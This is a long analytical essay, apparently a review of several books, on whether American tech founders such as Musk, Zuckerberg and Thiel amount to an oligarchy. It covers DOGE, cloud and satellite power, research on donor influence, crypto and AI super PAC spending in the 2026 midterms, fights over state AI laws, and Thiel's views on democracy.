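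The six essays disagree about whether founders are using governments or governments are using founders. Maha Rafi Atal, who wrote the introduction, thinks founders want to be sovereigns, with territory as well as influence. She points to Starbase, the company town around SpaceX's launch site in Texas, and to Praxis, a group backed by technology investors that has tried to buy Greenland. But her examples also show how easily governments can refuse. Greenland did not want to be bought, and after a public outcry, Nevada's governor dropped a 2021 proposal to let companies levy taxes and run courts if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested $1 billion.

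In another of the essays, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that the rivalry with China has turned technology companies into instruments of American strategy. They cite Musk's threats to cut off Starlink in Ukraine unless Kyiv agreed to a minerals deal as an example of private technology fused with state policy. But Reuters, which broke the story in February 2025, attributed the threat to American negotiators, and Musk called the report false. If Reuters was right, American officials were using a private company's satellites to threaten another country, which supports the essay's general argument better than a threat by Musk would.

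Cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing power, gives American companies a similar hold over foreign governments. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have 63 percent of the world market, with Amazon holding 30 percent, according to Sarah Logan's essay in the collection. Indonesia has moved its whole immigration service onto Amazon's cloud. European governments have tried and failed to build their own alternative, partly because European firms prefer the American services.

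Companies have occasionally cut off official customers. In September 2025 Microsoft stopped providing some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on its cloud. A few months earlier the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after Trump imposed sanctions on him, though the company denied suspending its services to the court. In that case, US policy seems to have affected a foreign official through Microsoft. Neither case is much evidence of founders' power. The power to cut off cloud customers belongs to the corporations, whoever runs them. Microsoft has a hired chief executive, and Bezos could be outvoted at Amazon.

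The most open fight over whether a company or the government sets the terms of use has been over artificial intelligence, where a supplier could refuse the government but risked losing its business to a competitor. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract that barred using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. In February 2026 Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label normally kept for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures against Anthropic in March, but an appeals court in Washington let a related designation stand in April.

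### DOGE

Musk's other source of power was his job at DOGE, which he held as a "special government employee", a temporary status for people who work no more than 130 days a year. At a rally in October 2024, he said he could cut at least $2 trillion from a federal budget of about $6.75 trillion. By January he was calling $1 trillion a good result, and in April he told Trump's cabinet to expect $150 billion in cuts.

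DOGE's website eventually claimed savings of $214 billion, but that figure is unreliable. Politico reviewed canceled contracts that DOGE had valued at $32.7 billion and found savings of about $1.4 billion. DOGE had often counted a contract's ceiling, the most an agency could spend under it, as money saved. Total federal spending rose about 4 percent that fiscal year, to roughly $7 trillion. Social Security, Medicare and interest payments all grew, and DOGE had little effect on them.

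It had a much larger effect on staff and programs. The government's personnel director said that about 317,000 employees left in 2025 and 68,000 joined. Roughly half of those who left had accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for several months. The administration canceled 83 percent of the programs of the foreign aid agency USAID and then closed it. A study in *The Lancet* projected that the aid cuts would lead to more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. That figure is a rough estimate from a model that assumes the cuts will last and nobody else will fill the gap.

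Courts reversed many of these measures, but few of the reversals lasted. In March 2025 judges in California and Maryland ordered agencies to reinstate thousands of recent hires they had fired. Higher courts suspended both orders within a month. A judge ruled that the dismantling of USAID had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended that ruling ten days later. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued. The staff of a closed office had usually left by the time a judge could rule on the closure.

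Alina Utrata, in her essay for Atal and colleagues, thinks DOGE's main innovation was to take over the government's computers. She argues that a person who controls the payment system can stop the money without having to persuade an official, as a lobbyist must. Musk had done something similar at Twitter, where he brought in young programmers loyal to him and locked out employees he distrusted. At federal agencies, DOGE's staff demanded access to sensitive systems, and officials who refused went on leave. Court papers showed that DOGE had "read-and-write" access to the Treasury's payment code, which would have let it change the code. Treasury officials said that one staff member had received that access by mistake and only briefly. A judge then restricted DOGE's access to the system, so the most alarming use of this power remained hypothetical.

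Musk's companies did gain from his position. Erin Lockwood, another of the essayists, describes how the American ambassador to the Gambia pressed its government to license Starlink while DOGE was cutting foreign aid. Lesotho promised a license in exchange for goodwill. The administration had proposed closing its embassies in both countries. State Department officials called the pressure an "alarming departure from standard diplomatic practice". India, Somalia and Vietnam, which faced Trump's tariffs, also hurried to assure Washington that they would welcome Starlink.

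The public could not vote on Musk, so his opponents targeted Tesla. Protesters in 250 cities urged people to sell their Teslas and their Tesla stock. The share price fell by nearly half between December 2024 and early April 2025, and analysts at JPMorgan blamed Musk's government role. Lockwood still considers the boycott a weak response, since most of the damage from Musk's government work had already happened. She is right about the aid cuts, but protesters would have had a harder time targeting a quiet donor. That supports Müller, who predicted in January 2025 that oligarchs who put themselves at the center of politics would become easier to attack.

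Farrell separates three aims people had for DOGE: making government efficient, destroying the parts conservatives disliked, and putting Musk's own people into powerful jobs. He says Musk's experiment ended in "miserable and abject failure". That seems fair for efficiency and Musk's appointments, but DOGE was much more successful at destroying parts of government, and Farrell expected others in the administration to continue doing so. In November 2025 Reuters reported that DOGE no longer existed as a separate body, eight months before its mandate was due to end. The next month Musk told a podcast that DOGE had been only somewhat successful and that he would not do it again.

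### Cohen's theory

Cohen tries to fit all these powers into one theory. She starts with "wealth offense", which in the United States means more than $2 trillion in hedge funds, venture capital and private equity. Venture capital also produces companies whose founders stay in charge. Usually, a company that grows by selling shares to the public must accept more oversight in return. Special shares break that bargain, and at companies that have them, she writes, "corporate choices are personal choices".

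People now work, trade and argue on platforms, clouds and payment systems, so whoever sets the terms of these systems makes rules for people who had no part in choosing him. Cohen calls the systems "personal sultanates" of their founders. She grants that the founders sometimes behave like ordinary businessmen, holding board meetings, filing disclosures and paying for large content-moderation departments.

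She then asks why regulators struggle to make companies obey them. American executives are rarely held personally responsible for what their companies do, and Section 230 protects the platforms from many lawsuits. The company pays any fine, and shareholders can't remove a founder who holds a majority of the votes. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over privacy and made Zuckerberg certify compliance every quarter. Rohit Chopra, a commissioner who dissented, said the order did not reduce Zuckerberg's power. Four years later the agency accused the company of repeatedly violating the order.

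In Cohen's account, the founders are also trying to change the state. Cryptocurrency was meant to provide money without governments, but its users needed exchanges, digital wallets and enforceable rules. Venture investors bought into the companies that supplied them. Those companies need a government strong enough to make their tokens trustworthy but too weak to control them closely. Congress gave them part of this in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which created a legal framework for tokens tied to the dollar. Cohen similarly thinks DOGE's main purpose was to make public institutions easier for oligarchs to direct, not only to shrink government or enrich Musk.

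She uses Winters's types of oligarchy to say where this might lead. She thinks the United States is moving away from the civil oligarchy he saw in 2011, toward either collective rule by the rich or the sultanistic kind, and she believes Musk wanted to be its strongman. She also says Trump sees himself as "oligarch-in-chief", which makes it quite possible that the founders lose.

She concludes that neither the laws that restrain corporations nor those that restrain officials are enough. Antitrust law, which she does not single out there, illustrates her reasoning. It deals with how large a company is and how it treats competitors. If the government had won its case against Meta and forced it to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, Zuckerberg would have lost two of the most popular apps in the world, but he would still have had 61 percent of the votes in the remaining company, and the buyer might have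 been another billionaire. The government lost that case in November 2025, two months after a judge who had found Google's search monopoly illegal declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser.

This is a good argument that antitrust alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the law is powerless. Founder control is created by law, and Congress or the stock exchanges could restrict it directly. Cohen allows for this when she says that better remedies may have to be "rediscovered" in the past. Washington Monthly's *How to Contain the Oligarchs* (2026) is more hopeful and lists places where oligarchies gave way to more equal democracies, among them 1930s Scandinavia and postwar Japan. The Japanese example is less encouraging than it sounds, because an occupying army broke up the great family holding companies.

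Cohen's larger claim depends partly on DOGE, which is the weak point of the theory. If DOGE was meant to hand the state to technology founders, it did so poorly, since Musk was out within five months. The president kept the powers that DOGE tested, such as freezing payments and firing civil servants in large numbers.

### Founders as courtiers

Farrell offers a rival reading. He thinks fear and self-interest hold the alliance together more than ideology does. He had already likened American executives to Russian businessmen in need of a protector, and in an interview with the magazine *Le Grand Continent* he compared them with nobles at the court of Louis XIV. In his account, Trump and a few people around him give out favors and play the executives against one another. When Trump toured the Gulf states in May 2025, the chief executives followed him "like little ducklings trailing after their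 mother duck", and Musk was upset because Altman was getting the attention. An executive who speaks out may suffer for it, and one who stays home may see a competitor get the deal.

The legal settlements of 2025 fit this reading well. Trump had sued Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for suspending his accounts in 2021, and a judge had already dismissed the Twitter case. Meta nevertheless paid $25 million to settle in January 2025, and X paid about $10 million in February, while its owner, Elon Musk, was working for Trump. YouTube settled for $24.5 million in September. Despite Meta's settlement, the government took the company to trial in April, and Meta won through a judge's ruling rather than the president's intervention.

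Chip companies had an even harder time. In August 2025 Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign, and about two weeks later the government took roughly 10 percent of the company, mostly in exchange for subsidies that the Biden administration had already promised. Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China. In December Trump let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip there and asked for 25 percent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, had lobbied hard for the sales and got them on Trump's terms. After Trump threatened to put a tariff on iPhones, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, promised another $100 billion of American investment and gave him a gold and glass plaque.

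These are strong cases of dependence, but Cook and Tan are hired managers and Huang owns less than 4 percent of Nvidia. They are poor examples of what Cohen means by a tech oligarch, so their cases cannot refute her. Musk is the best test because he had the votes, the platform, the satellites and the government post all at once.

Musk left the government on May 30, 2025, with a farewell ceremony in the Oval Office. Lockwood places the feud before he left, but the open break came six days later. Musk had been attacking Trump's tax and spending bill as wasteful. The bill also ended tax credits for electric car buyers, and Trump had just withdrawn the nomination of Musk's friend Jared Isaacman to run NASA. On June 5 Trump wrote that the easiest way to save billions was to cancel Musk's government contracts and subsidies. Tesla's shares fell 14 percent that day. Musk said SpaceX would retire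 its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but reversed himself within hours.

Trump couldn't carry out his threat either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the Pentagon and NASA could not do without most of them. SpaceX made about half of the world's orbital launches that year. Musk announced a new political party in July but did not build it. In September he and Trump shook hands at the memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk, and in November he attended a White House dinner for the Saudi crown prince. Trump nominated Isaacman again that month, and the Senate confirmed him in December.

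The courtier and oligarch readings each explain some of these cases. Musk lost his office, his influence over appointments and a great deal of money in a few days, as a courtier would. He kept SpaceX, which the president could not punish without hurting the Pentagon. The Starlink licenses in Africa fit the courtier reading, because those governments were afraid of what the United States would do with aid and tariffs. Kherson in 2022 fits the oligarch reading, because Musk needed nobody's permission. Zuckerberg's voting control of Meta also fits the oligarch reading, though it doesn't help him when a president threatens the company from outside.

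Scholars who study authoritarian governments tend to expect the state to prevail over oligarchs. The Atlantic (2025) describes how Putin offered 21 of Russia's oligarchs a bargain early in his presidency, and those who refused it later went to prison or into exile. In "The Disposable Oligarchs" (*Foreign Affairs*), Christopher Hartwell and Tricia Olsen argue that wealthy elites come to regret their bargains with authoritarians, according to a summary by ZHAW, Hartwell's university in Switzerland. *Twilight of the oligarchs* (2026), a London School of Economics commentary, predicts that billionaires will lose their independence to a "state-dominated kleptocracy". The political scientist David Szakonyi took the opposite view in *America's Oligarchs Could Be Even More Powerful Than Russia's* (2024). He was writing a month after the 2024 election, when megadonors such as Musk seemed to him to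 be taking over the government.

The Russian comparison overstates what an American president can do. Anthropic sued and won at least a temporary injunction, and nobody in these quarrels went to prison. Farrell does not think the billionaires are merely courtiers. He told the economist Paul Krugman (2025), in *Talking with Henry Farrell*, that it had become hard to tell where the interests of well-connected companies end and the national interest begins. In that situation, the government can more easily favor one founder over another than do without all of them. *The Washington Post* reported that after Musk threatened to retire Dragon, NASA and Pentagon officials urged his competitors, including Bezos's Blue Origin, to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster.

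## How much does the founders' money decide elections and laws?

Musk could cut off a satellite connection on his own authority, but he cannot change a law without Congress. People who call him an oligarch usually believe that his money can get laws changed too. Political scientists have tested the broader claim that American policy follows the wishes of the rich and ignores everyone else.

The best-known test is by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They gathered 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored or opposed a particular change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the ninetieth percentile, and counted the powerful interest groups on each side. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

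Gilens and Page found that the wishes of affluent people, interest groups and average citizens each predicted policy when considered alone. They then put all three into one regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. The affluent still had a strong effect (a coefficient of 0.76), as did interest groups (0.56), but the effect of average citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. By the model's estimate, the government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time if one in five affluent people favored it and about 45 percent of the time if four in five did, while support among average citizens made almost no difference.

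Gilens and Page did not use the word "oligarchy" for their result, as Omar Bashir (2015) noted in a critique, but headlines announced that the United States was one. They did count Winters's theory among those they were testing. Their "economic elites" were also less wealthy than the headlines implied. A household at the ninetieth percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, which two experienced nurses could earn together. Gilens and Page argued that the views of the richest 2 percent are much closer to those of the top tenth than to those of the average citizen, so the very rich probably have even more influence than their figures show. That is a reasonable guess about people with a few million dollars, but it tells us little about a few dozen founders, and the data stop in 2002, two years before Zuckerberg started Facebook.

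### When the rich and the middle disagree

The rich and the middle class mostly want the same policies, which makes it hard to tell whom the government is listening to. Only the few policies they disagree on can show whose wishes it is following. If the government also sometimes changes policy for its own reasons, a few coincidences among those cases can make one group look all-powerful and the other irrelevant.

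In Gilens and Page's data, the correlation between the two groups' preferences is 0.94, where 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect step. Gilens and Page thought that some of this came from survey errors common to both groups, and their correction lowered the figure to 0.78. The correction matters because a correlation of *r* between two factors in a regression multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − *r*²), which is about 2.6 at 0.78 and 8.6 at 0.94.

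To test Gilens and Page's method, Bashir generated artificial data with the same correlations as the real data but with effects he had chosen, then ran a regression like theirs to see if it would recover those effects. When he gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the regression still estimated it as essentially zero in over a fifth of the trials. This does not show that average citizens have influence. By Bashir's calculation, a true effect near zero is more likely than an effect of 0.4 to produce the published result. But it is only about two and a half times as likely, which is weak evidence that ordinary people have no influence at all.

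A simpler approach is to look only at the questions on which the rich and the middle class disagreed. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 percent of them. On the other 185, one group wanted a change and the other did not.

| Who wanted the change | Government made it | Government did not |
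|---|---|---|
| The rich, against the middle (107) | 40 | 67 |
| The middle, against the rich (78) | 20 | 58 |

When the rich and the middle disagreed, the rich got their way in 98 cases and the middle in 87, so the rich won 53 percent of the time. Chance could easily produce that margin. Gilens and Page's own data therefore contradict their claim that a majority of citizens generally loses when it disagrees with economic elites.

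The 53 percent figure overstates the middle class's influence, however. American government blocks most proposals, whoever wants them, and 67 of the middle class's 87 wins were changes that did not happen. The government adopted 37 percent of the changes that only the rich wanted and 26 percent of those that only the middle class wanted. Branham and colleagues calculated that the rich netted one extra win every other year, and added that such small advantages may build up over time.

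The extra wins did not all push policy to the right. The rich got the abortion pill RU-486 and the NAFTA trade agreement over middle-class opposition. Bashir found at least nine questions about NAFTA in the data, each counted as a separate win for the rich. Peter Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), found that even where the groups' support differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had listened only to the middle.

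Gilens and Page can fairly answer that getting what you want is different from having influence. If the rich decided every law but usually agreed with the middle class, the middle class would still be happy with most laws. The real disagreement is over whether the middle class has influence or just wants the same things as the rich. The data cannot settle this, because the two groups want different things in too few cases and the regression is too unreliable.

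Gilens and Page observed that proposals were especially unlikely to pass when both affluent people and interest groups opposed them. These were mostly tax increases, so the pattern fits Winters's account of wealth defense. Gilens and Page also recalled an argument by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who thought that business tends to beat ordinary citizens when few people are watching. Their data can't test that, because pollsters ask about issues the public has heard of rather than obscure ones such as the rules for dollar-backed crypto tokens.

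### Who pays for campaigns

Campaign finance records contain more information about billionaires than the surveys do. In March 2026, The New York Times' *The Scale of Billionaires’ Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics* reported that 300 billionaires and their immediate families had given more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19 percent of all contributions. Five presidential elections earlier, their share was 0.3 percent, according to the passage quoted in Political Wire's *Billionaires Are Swaying Elections Everywhere* (2026). Between those elections, the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision cleared the way for super PACs.

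*The Washington Post* arrived at a lower figure because it counted the 100 richest Americans, who spent $46 million on elections in 2004 and more than $1 billion in 2024. The 2024 total was one dollar in every 13 spent, SCETV's *Billionaires and Politics* (2026) reported. Some of the very richest give little, while others with smaller fortunes give a great deal. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (2025), a report by Americans for Tax Fairness, an advocacy group that wants higher taxes on the rich, found that the top 100 donor families alone had given $2.6 billion.

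Musk gave about $290 million in the 2024 federal elections, nearly 2 percent of the total. The following spring, he and groups he funded spent more than $20 million on a race for Wisconsin's supreme court, and he handed out million-dollar checks to voters at a rally in Green Bay. His candidate lost by 10 points. In May 2025 Musk said he would spend a lot less on politics in future. *Elon Musk Shows Us Why Oligarchy is a Danger* (Krugman, 2026) cites a *Times* report that by October 2026 he was giving even more to help Republicans in the midterms than he had in 2024. Democrats still won control of Congress.

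These sums show that billionaires pay for much more of American politics than they used to, but not how many votes the money changed. Donors prefer candidates who can win. The *Times* used Montana's 2024 Senate race as an example of the new era. Billionaires put about $47 million behind the Republican challenger, Tim Sheehy, and he won. But Trump carried Montana by about 20 points on the same day, so Sheehy might well have won with far less.

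The economist Steven Levitt found a way around this problem in the 1990s. He compared U.S. House races in which the same two candidates had faced each other more than once, so their personal appeal mostly canceled out. An extra $100,000 moved the result by less than a third of a percentage point, and he concluded that spending mattered very little, whoever did it. The races he studied took place between 1972 and 1990, before super PACs existed, and none involved anyone spending $60 million against one candidate.

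### The 2026 midterms

Crypto and AI companies' super PACs spent about $250 million on the November 2026 congressional elections, according to the writer Molly White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*. White is a long-standing critic of the crypto industry, and her readers fund the tracker behind these figures. She compiles them from campaign filings and sorts the races by how competitive they were.

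About $170 million of the total came from crypto, most of it through Fairshake, a super PAC funded mainly by crypto companies, including Coinbase and Ripple, and by Andreessen's investment firm. Much of this was company money, so the figure only partly reflects how founders spend their own fortunes. A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of its 93 races.

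White's count is almost the same, but she separates the races by how competitive they were. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was already a clear or likely favorite, and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. She thinks the money spent on favorites rewards friendly politicians and inflates Fairshake's win rate. About half of the $154.5 million Fairshake spent went to candidates who lost.

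The most expensive defeat was in Ohio. Fairshake spent about $40 million against the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown in 2024 and, when he lost, boasted that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat, which Vance had given up to become vice president. He won, although the industry spent $64 million to stop him.

White's bias could have affected which races she called competitive, but it matters little for the Ohio result or the totals. The spokesman counts 86 wins and she counts 84, so they disagree only about what the wins show. Her argument is stronger, because winning a safe seat is no evidence of influence. But her own figures are not strong evidence that the money was useless. Ten wins out of 18 is about what chance would produce, which is consistent with money having no effect but also with each side's money offsetting the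 other's. In the general election, the losing candidates Fairshake spent the most on were Republicans in a good year for Democrats, and some of them may have lost by less than they would have without the money.

The industry did better in primaries, which makes sense because turnout is low and voters can't choose by party. Crypto super PACs put $48.5 million into competitive primaries and runoffs, and $30.8 million of it backed winners. The money still failed in some races. The super PACs spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in her primary, and she went on to win Illinois's Senate seat.

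Alina Maria Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the AI companies' super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another of the biggest donors. The most the network spent on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

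Leading the Future had mostly avoided such races. A few days before the election, Matt Sledge found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (The Intercept, 2026) that only 5 percent of the AI groups' spending had gone to contested general-election races. They had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, much of it in one New York district where rival AI networks were fighting each other. Sledge's sources thought the industry had retreated because people had turned against data centers and feared for their jobs. On election day, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

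### Lost races and lost laws

Dresdale had made a similar case in June, before the midterms, in "The Oligarchy Myth". His main example was the investor Tom Steyer, who spent more than $200 million of his own money running for governor of California. Steyer outspent the Democrat Xavier Becerra on advertising by nearly twenty to one but did not reach the November ballot. He had also spent nearly $350 million on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries without winning a delegate. Michael Bloomberg spent over $1 billion in the same primaries and won only American Samoa.

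The failed presidential campaigns of Steyer and Bloomberg don't fully support Dresdale's argument, as he partly concedes. A billionaire who runs for office has to persuade people to vote for a billionaire, whereas a donor can back a candidate voters already like.

Dresdale's examples from legislation are better. In 2013 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce spent $50 million supporting immigration reform, and Zuckerberg's Fwd.us lobbied for it too, but it failed in the House after conservative voters revolted. Big business did not ask for Trump's tariffs or his deportations. New York and California, home to 38 percent of the country's billionaires, have some of its highest top tax rates, and several billionaires have left California to escape a proposed wealth tax.

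Critics of the founders mainly reply that money also works through fear, access and issues that few voters notice, none of which show up in election results.

The argument that money influences politicians through fear is strongest for crypto. Fairshake builds up a huge fund, punishes a few opponents and gives money to friends in both parties, a method Sledge says the AI networks copied. A senator who has seen $40 million spent against a colleague may vote the industry's way, and no spending record will show why. In June 2025, seven months after Brown's defeat, 18 Democratic senators voted for the GENIUS Act, the industry's first big law. Some of them would probably have done so without Fairshake, because they thought weak rules were better than none. If fear was the main reason, Brown's return should make Democrats braver. White expects it to, and says Fairshake's dominance is now "significantly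 diminished".

Access is harder to measure, because a donor and a president can want the same thing. Jeff Yass, a Wall Street financier and major investor in TikTok, gave $16 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump's candidates. Americans for Tax Fairness' *No Kings–No Billionaire Kingmakers, Either* points out that the gifts came while Trump was deciding whether to delay the forced sale of the app. He delayed it repeatedly. The timing is suspicious, but Trump also credited TikTok with helping him among young voters, and a ban would have annoyed millions of Americans.

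On laws, critics can point to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that Trump signed in July 2025. In an essay published by the Stone Center (2025) at the City University of New York, Krugman wrote that billionaires loved the bill even though the public hated all its main provisions. He overstated this, since the tax break for tips was popular, but polls found that more people opposed the bill than supported it. It made most of Trump's 2017 tax cuts permanent, which is the kind of wealth defense Winters describes. The AI industry also wanted something from the bill.

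### The fight over state AI laws

By 2025 American states had begun to pass their own laws on artificial intelligence, and the industry wanted Congress to override them, a step known as pre-emption. Companies complained about having to follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents answered that Congress had passed almost no rules on AI, so overriding the state laws would leave the industry with hardly any regulation.

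In May 2025 the House added a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws to its version of the tax bill, which then passed by a single vote. The ban was a quiet issue of the kind Schattschneider had in mind. It took up a few paragraphs in a bill of about a thousand pages, and Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was there.

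Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban on state AI laws, as did 17 Republican governors, child-safety campaigners and Bannon. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects its musicians from AI imitations, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opposition was weaker than the vote suggests, because Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once they knew they had lost. But Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had reportedly lobbied for the ban, and a Republican Congress still removed it from a bill that otherwise greatly benefited the rich.

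The industry's backers then tried other routes. Leading the Future appeared the next month, and one of its goals was a single national rulebook in place of state laws. That autumn House leaders looked for a way to put pre-emption into the annual defense bill and failed again. In December Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then Trump's adviser on AI and crypto, had pushed for the order. A president can't repeal a state law by order, however, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for a law that would override many of the states' rules.

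Congress has not passed the national AI rulebook that Leading the Future wants. California's law on the most advanced AI models has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left when the midterm campaign ended, and it must now seek its rulebook from a Democratic Congress.

Of the critics' three replies, the pre-emption fight best supports the one about access. Sacks got his order without having to win an election, and it gave the industry a government lawyer to use against the states. Secrecy worked in the House until people noticed. Fear has not worked yet, though Leading the Future's fund is new and the crypto industry needed a famous victim before it got its law. The fight is an imperfect test of what "the founders" can do, because Anthropic, one of the largest AI companies, was paying for the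 other side.

### Car dealers and trillionaires

Another objection is that critics are watching the wrong rich people. The economists Owen Zidar of Princeton and Eric Zwick of Chicago made it in *The Everywhere Millionaire*, a 2026 book based on more than a decade of work with anonymous tax records. They linked private businesses to their owners, a connection missing from the tax authorities' own data. NPR's *The powerful millionaires hiding in plain sight* (2026) reported their estimate that about three million Americans own private businesses and are worth more than $5 million, with an average fortune of around $25 million. These "Main Street Millionaires" include car dealers, beer distributors, dentists with several offices, and a maker of frozen quiches. Together they have more than 13 times the wealth of the Forbes 400, a list of the richest Americans.

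Millionaire business owners have political power too, according to Zidar and Zwick. They have won large tax cuts and rules that keep out competitors. Car dealers are the clearest case. The Economist's *American capitalism is run by millionaires, not billionaires* describes how most states forbid or severely limit direct sales by carmakers, which protects dealers from Tesla. Nearly 10,000 dealerships have at least one owner in the top 0.1 percent of incomes, and every congressional district has dealers. In an interview for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Congress Protects Car Dealers More than Elon Musk* (2026), Zwick said that most people have "a wildly distorted view of reality" about who is rich.

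Some people on the left agree with him. *American capitalism isn't just billionaires* (2026), a review of the book in *Jacobin*, said that socialists should pay more attention to middling capitalists, who often use their wealth for right-wing causes. Cameron Cummins-Smith's review in *Liberal Currents*, *Millionaires Everywhere for Those With the Eyes to See* (2026), accepted that billionaires are powerful but stressed that they are far outnumbered by the Main Street Millionaires.

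Krugman replied in October that the numbers are misleading. The Forbes 400 own only about 4 percent of American wealth, but 300 billionaires gave 19 percent of the campaign money. The richest 1 percent held 23.2 percent of the nation's wealth in 1979 and hold 38.3 percent today, and most of that increase went to the richest 0.01 percent. Contribution totals also don't count the influence a billionaire can gain by buying a platform or a television network. Krugman cited Musk's purchase of Twitter and, in *Democracy in an Age of Powermaxxing*, the Ellison family's control of CBS. He concluded that only smaller fortunes would solve the problem.

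Krugman expected Musk's money to fail in the midterms, "this time", because Trump was unpopular. He thought it might have worked if Trump had been a better president. He may be right, but that would mean voters' opinion of the president mattered more than the money of the world's richest man. Krugman's better evidence is Musk's control of X, which he keeps whether or not his candidates win.

The two sides are mostly describing different kinds of power. Car dealers, like farmers and doctors, have power as a large lobby with members everywhere, though no single dealer matters much. Musk can act alone on any subject that interests him. Zidar and Zwick have not shown that he lacks power, nor has Krugman shown that founders are the main reason American law favors the rich. The tax act of 2025 made permanent a 20 percent deduction for owners of private businesses, which is worth a great deal to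 the Main Street Millionaires and very little to Zuckerberg, whose fortune is in Meta's shares.

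## What have the founders themselves said about democracy?

The founders have published so much that the critic Evgeny Morozov calls them "oligarch-intellectuals". Their own words are the most direct evidence for the second claim, that they want to weaken democracy. Critics most often cite texts by Thiel, Andreessen, Musk, Balaji Srinivasan and Alex Karp, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel and runs it. In these texts, none of the five proposes abolishing elections. Thiel and Srinivasan look for ways to leave existing states, Andreessen and Musk want regulators to have much less power, and Karp wants the industry to work for the government.

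### Leaving the state

"I no longer believe that freedom and democracy are compatible," Thiel wrote in *The Education of a Libertarian* (2009), an essay for Cato Unbound, a libertarian think tank's online journal. By freedom he largely meant the usual libertarian idea of a small state and free markets. He had concluded that capitalism "simply is not that popular with the crowd", and the bailouts after the recent financial crash seemed to him to prove that voters would keep choosing more government. He wrote that since the 1920s, the growth in the number of people on welfare and the extension of the vote to women, two groups "notoriously tough for libertarians", had made "capitalist democracy" an oxymoron.

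Peter Thiel wanted to escape politics through technology. He had hoped PayPal would create a currency beyond any government's control. He also looked to outer space, though he expected little there before 2050, and to "seasteading", or building settlements on the open ocean. He wrote that politics and technology were in a "deadly race", and that the result might depend on one person who built "the machinery of freedom".

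The remark about women caused an uproar, and Thiel answered it in *Your Suffrage Isn't in Danger. Your Other Rights Are* (2009). He called it absurd to suggest that anyone would take away women's votes or that doing so would solve anything. He did not think any class of people should lose the vote, but he had "little hope that voting will make things better". He had never proposed disenfranchising women, and he did not retract his sentence about freedom and democracy.

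Jacobin's *Peter Thiel, Would-Be Philosopher King, Takes on Democracy* (2025) describes Thiel's program as "authoritarian control disguised as innovation", citing his investments and political bets as well as his words. The 2009 essay does not go that far, but it does contain a milder threat. If private money ended what Thiel called "monetary sovereignty", people could still vote but would no longer control one of the main things governments do. His premise that freedom and democracy are incompatible is also doubtful. The Cato Institute's own Human Freedom Index regularly ranks Switzerland, New Zealand and Denmark at or near the top, and all three are democracies in which women vote.

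Thiel did not follow his own advice for long. He gave the Seasteading Institute $500,000 in 2008, but in 2017 he told *The New York Times* that ocean settlements were not quite feasible and still very far off. By then he had given $1.25 million to help elect Trump. In 2022 he spent about $15 million each on the Senate campaigns of Vance and Blake Masters, another former employee, which suggests that he did not think voting was useless. In 2023 he told *The Atlantic* that he would give nothing in the next presidential race, and he described voting for Trump as a "not very articulate scream for help".

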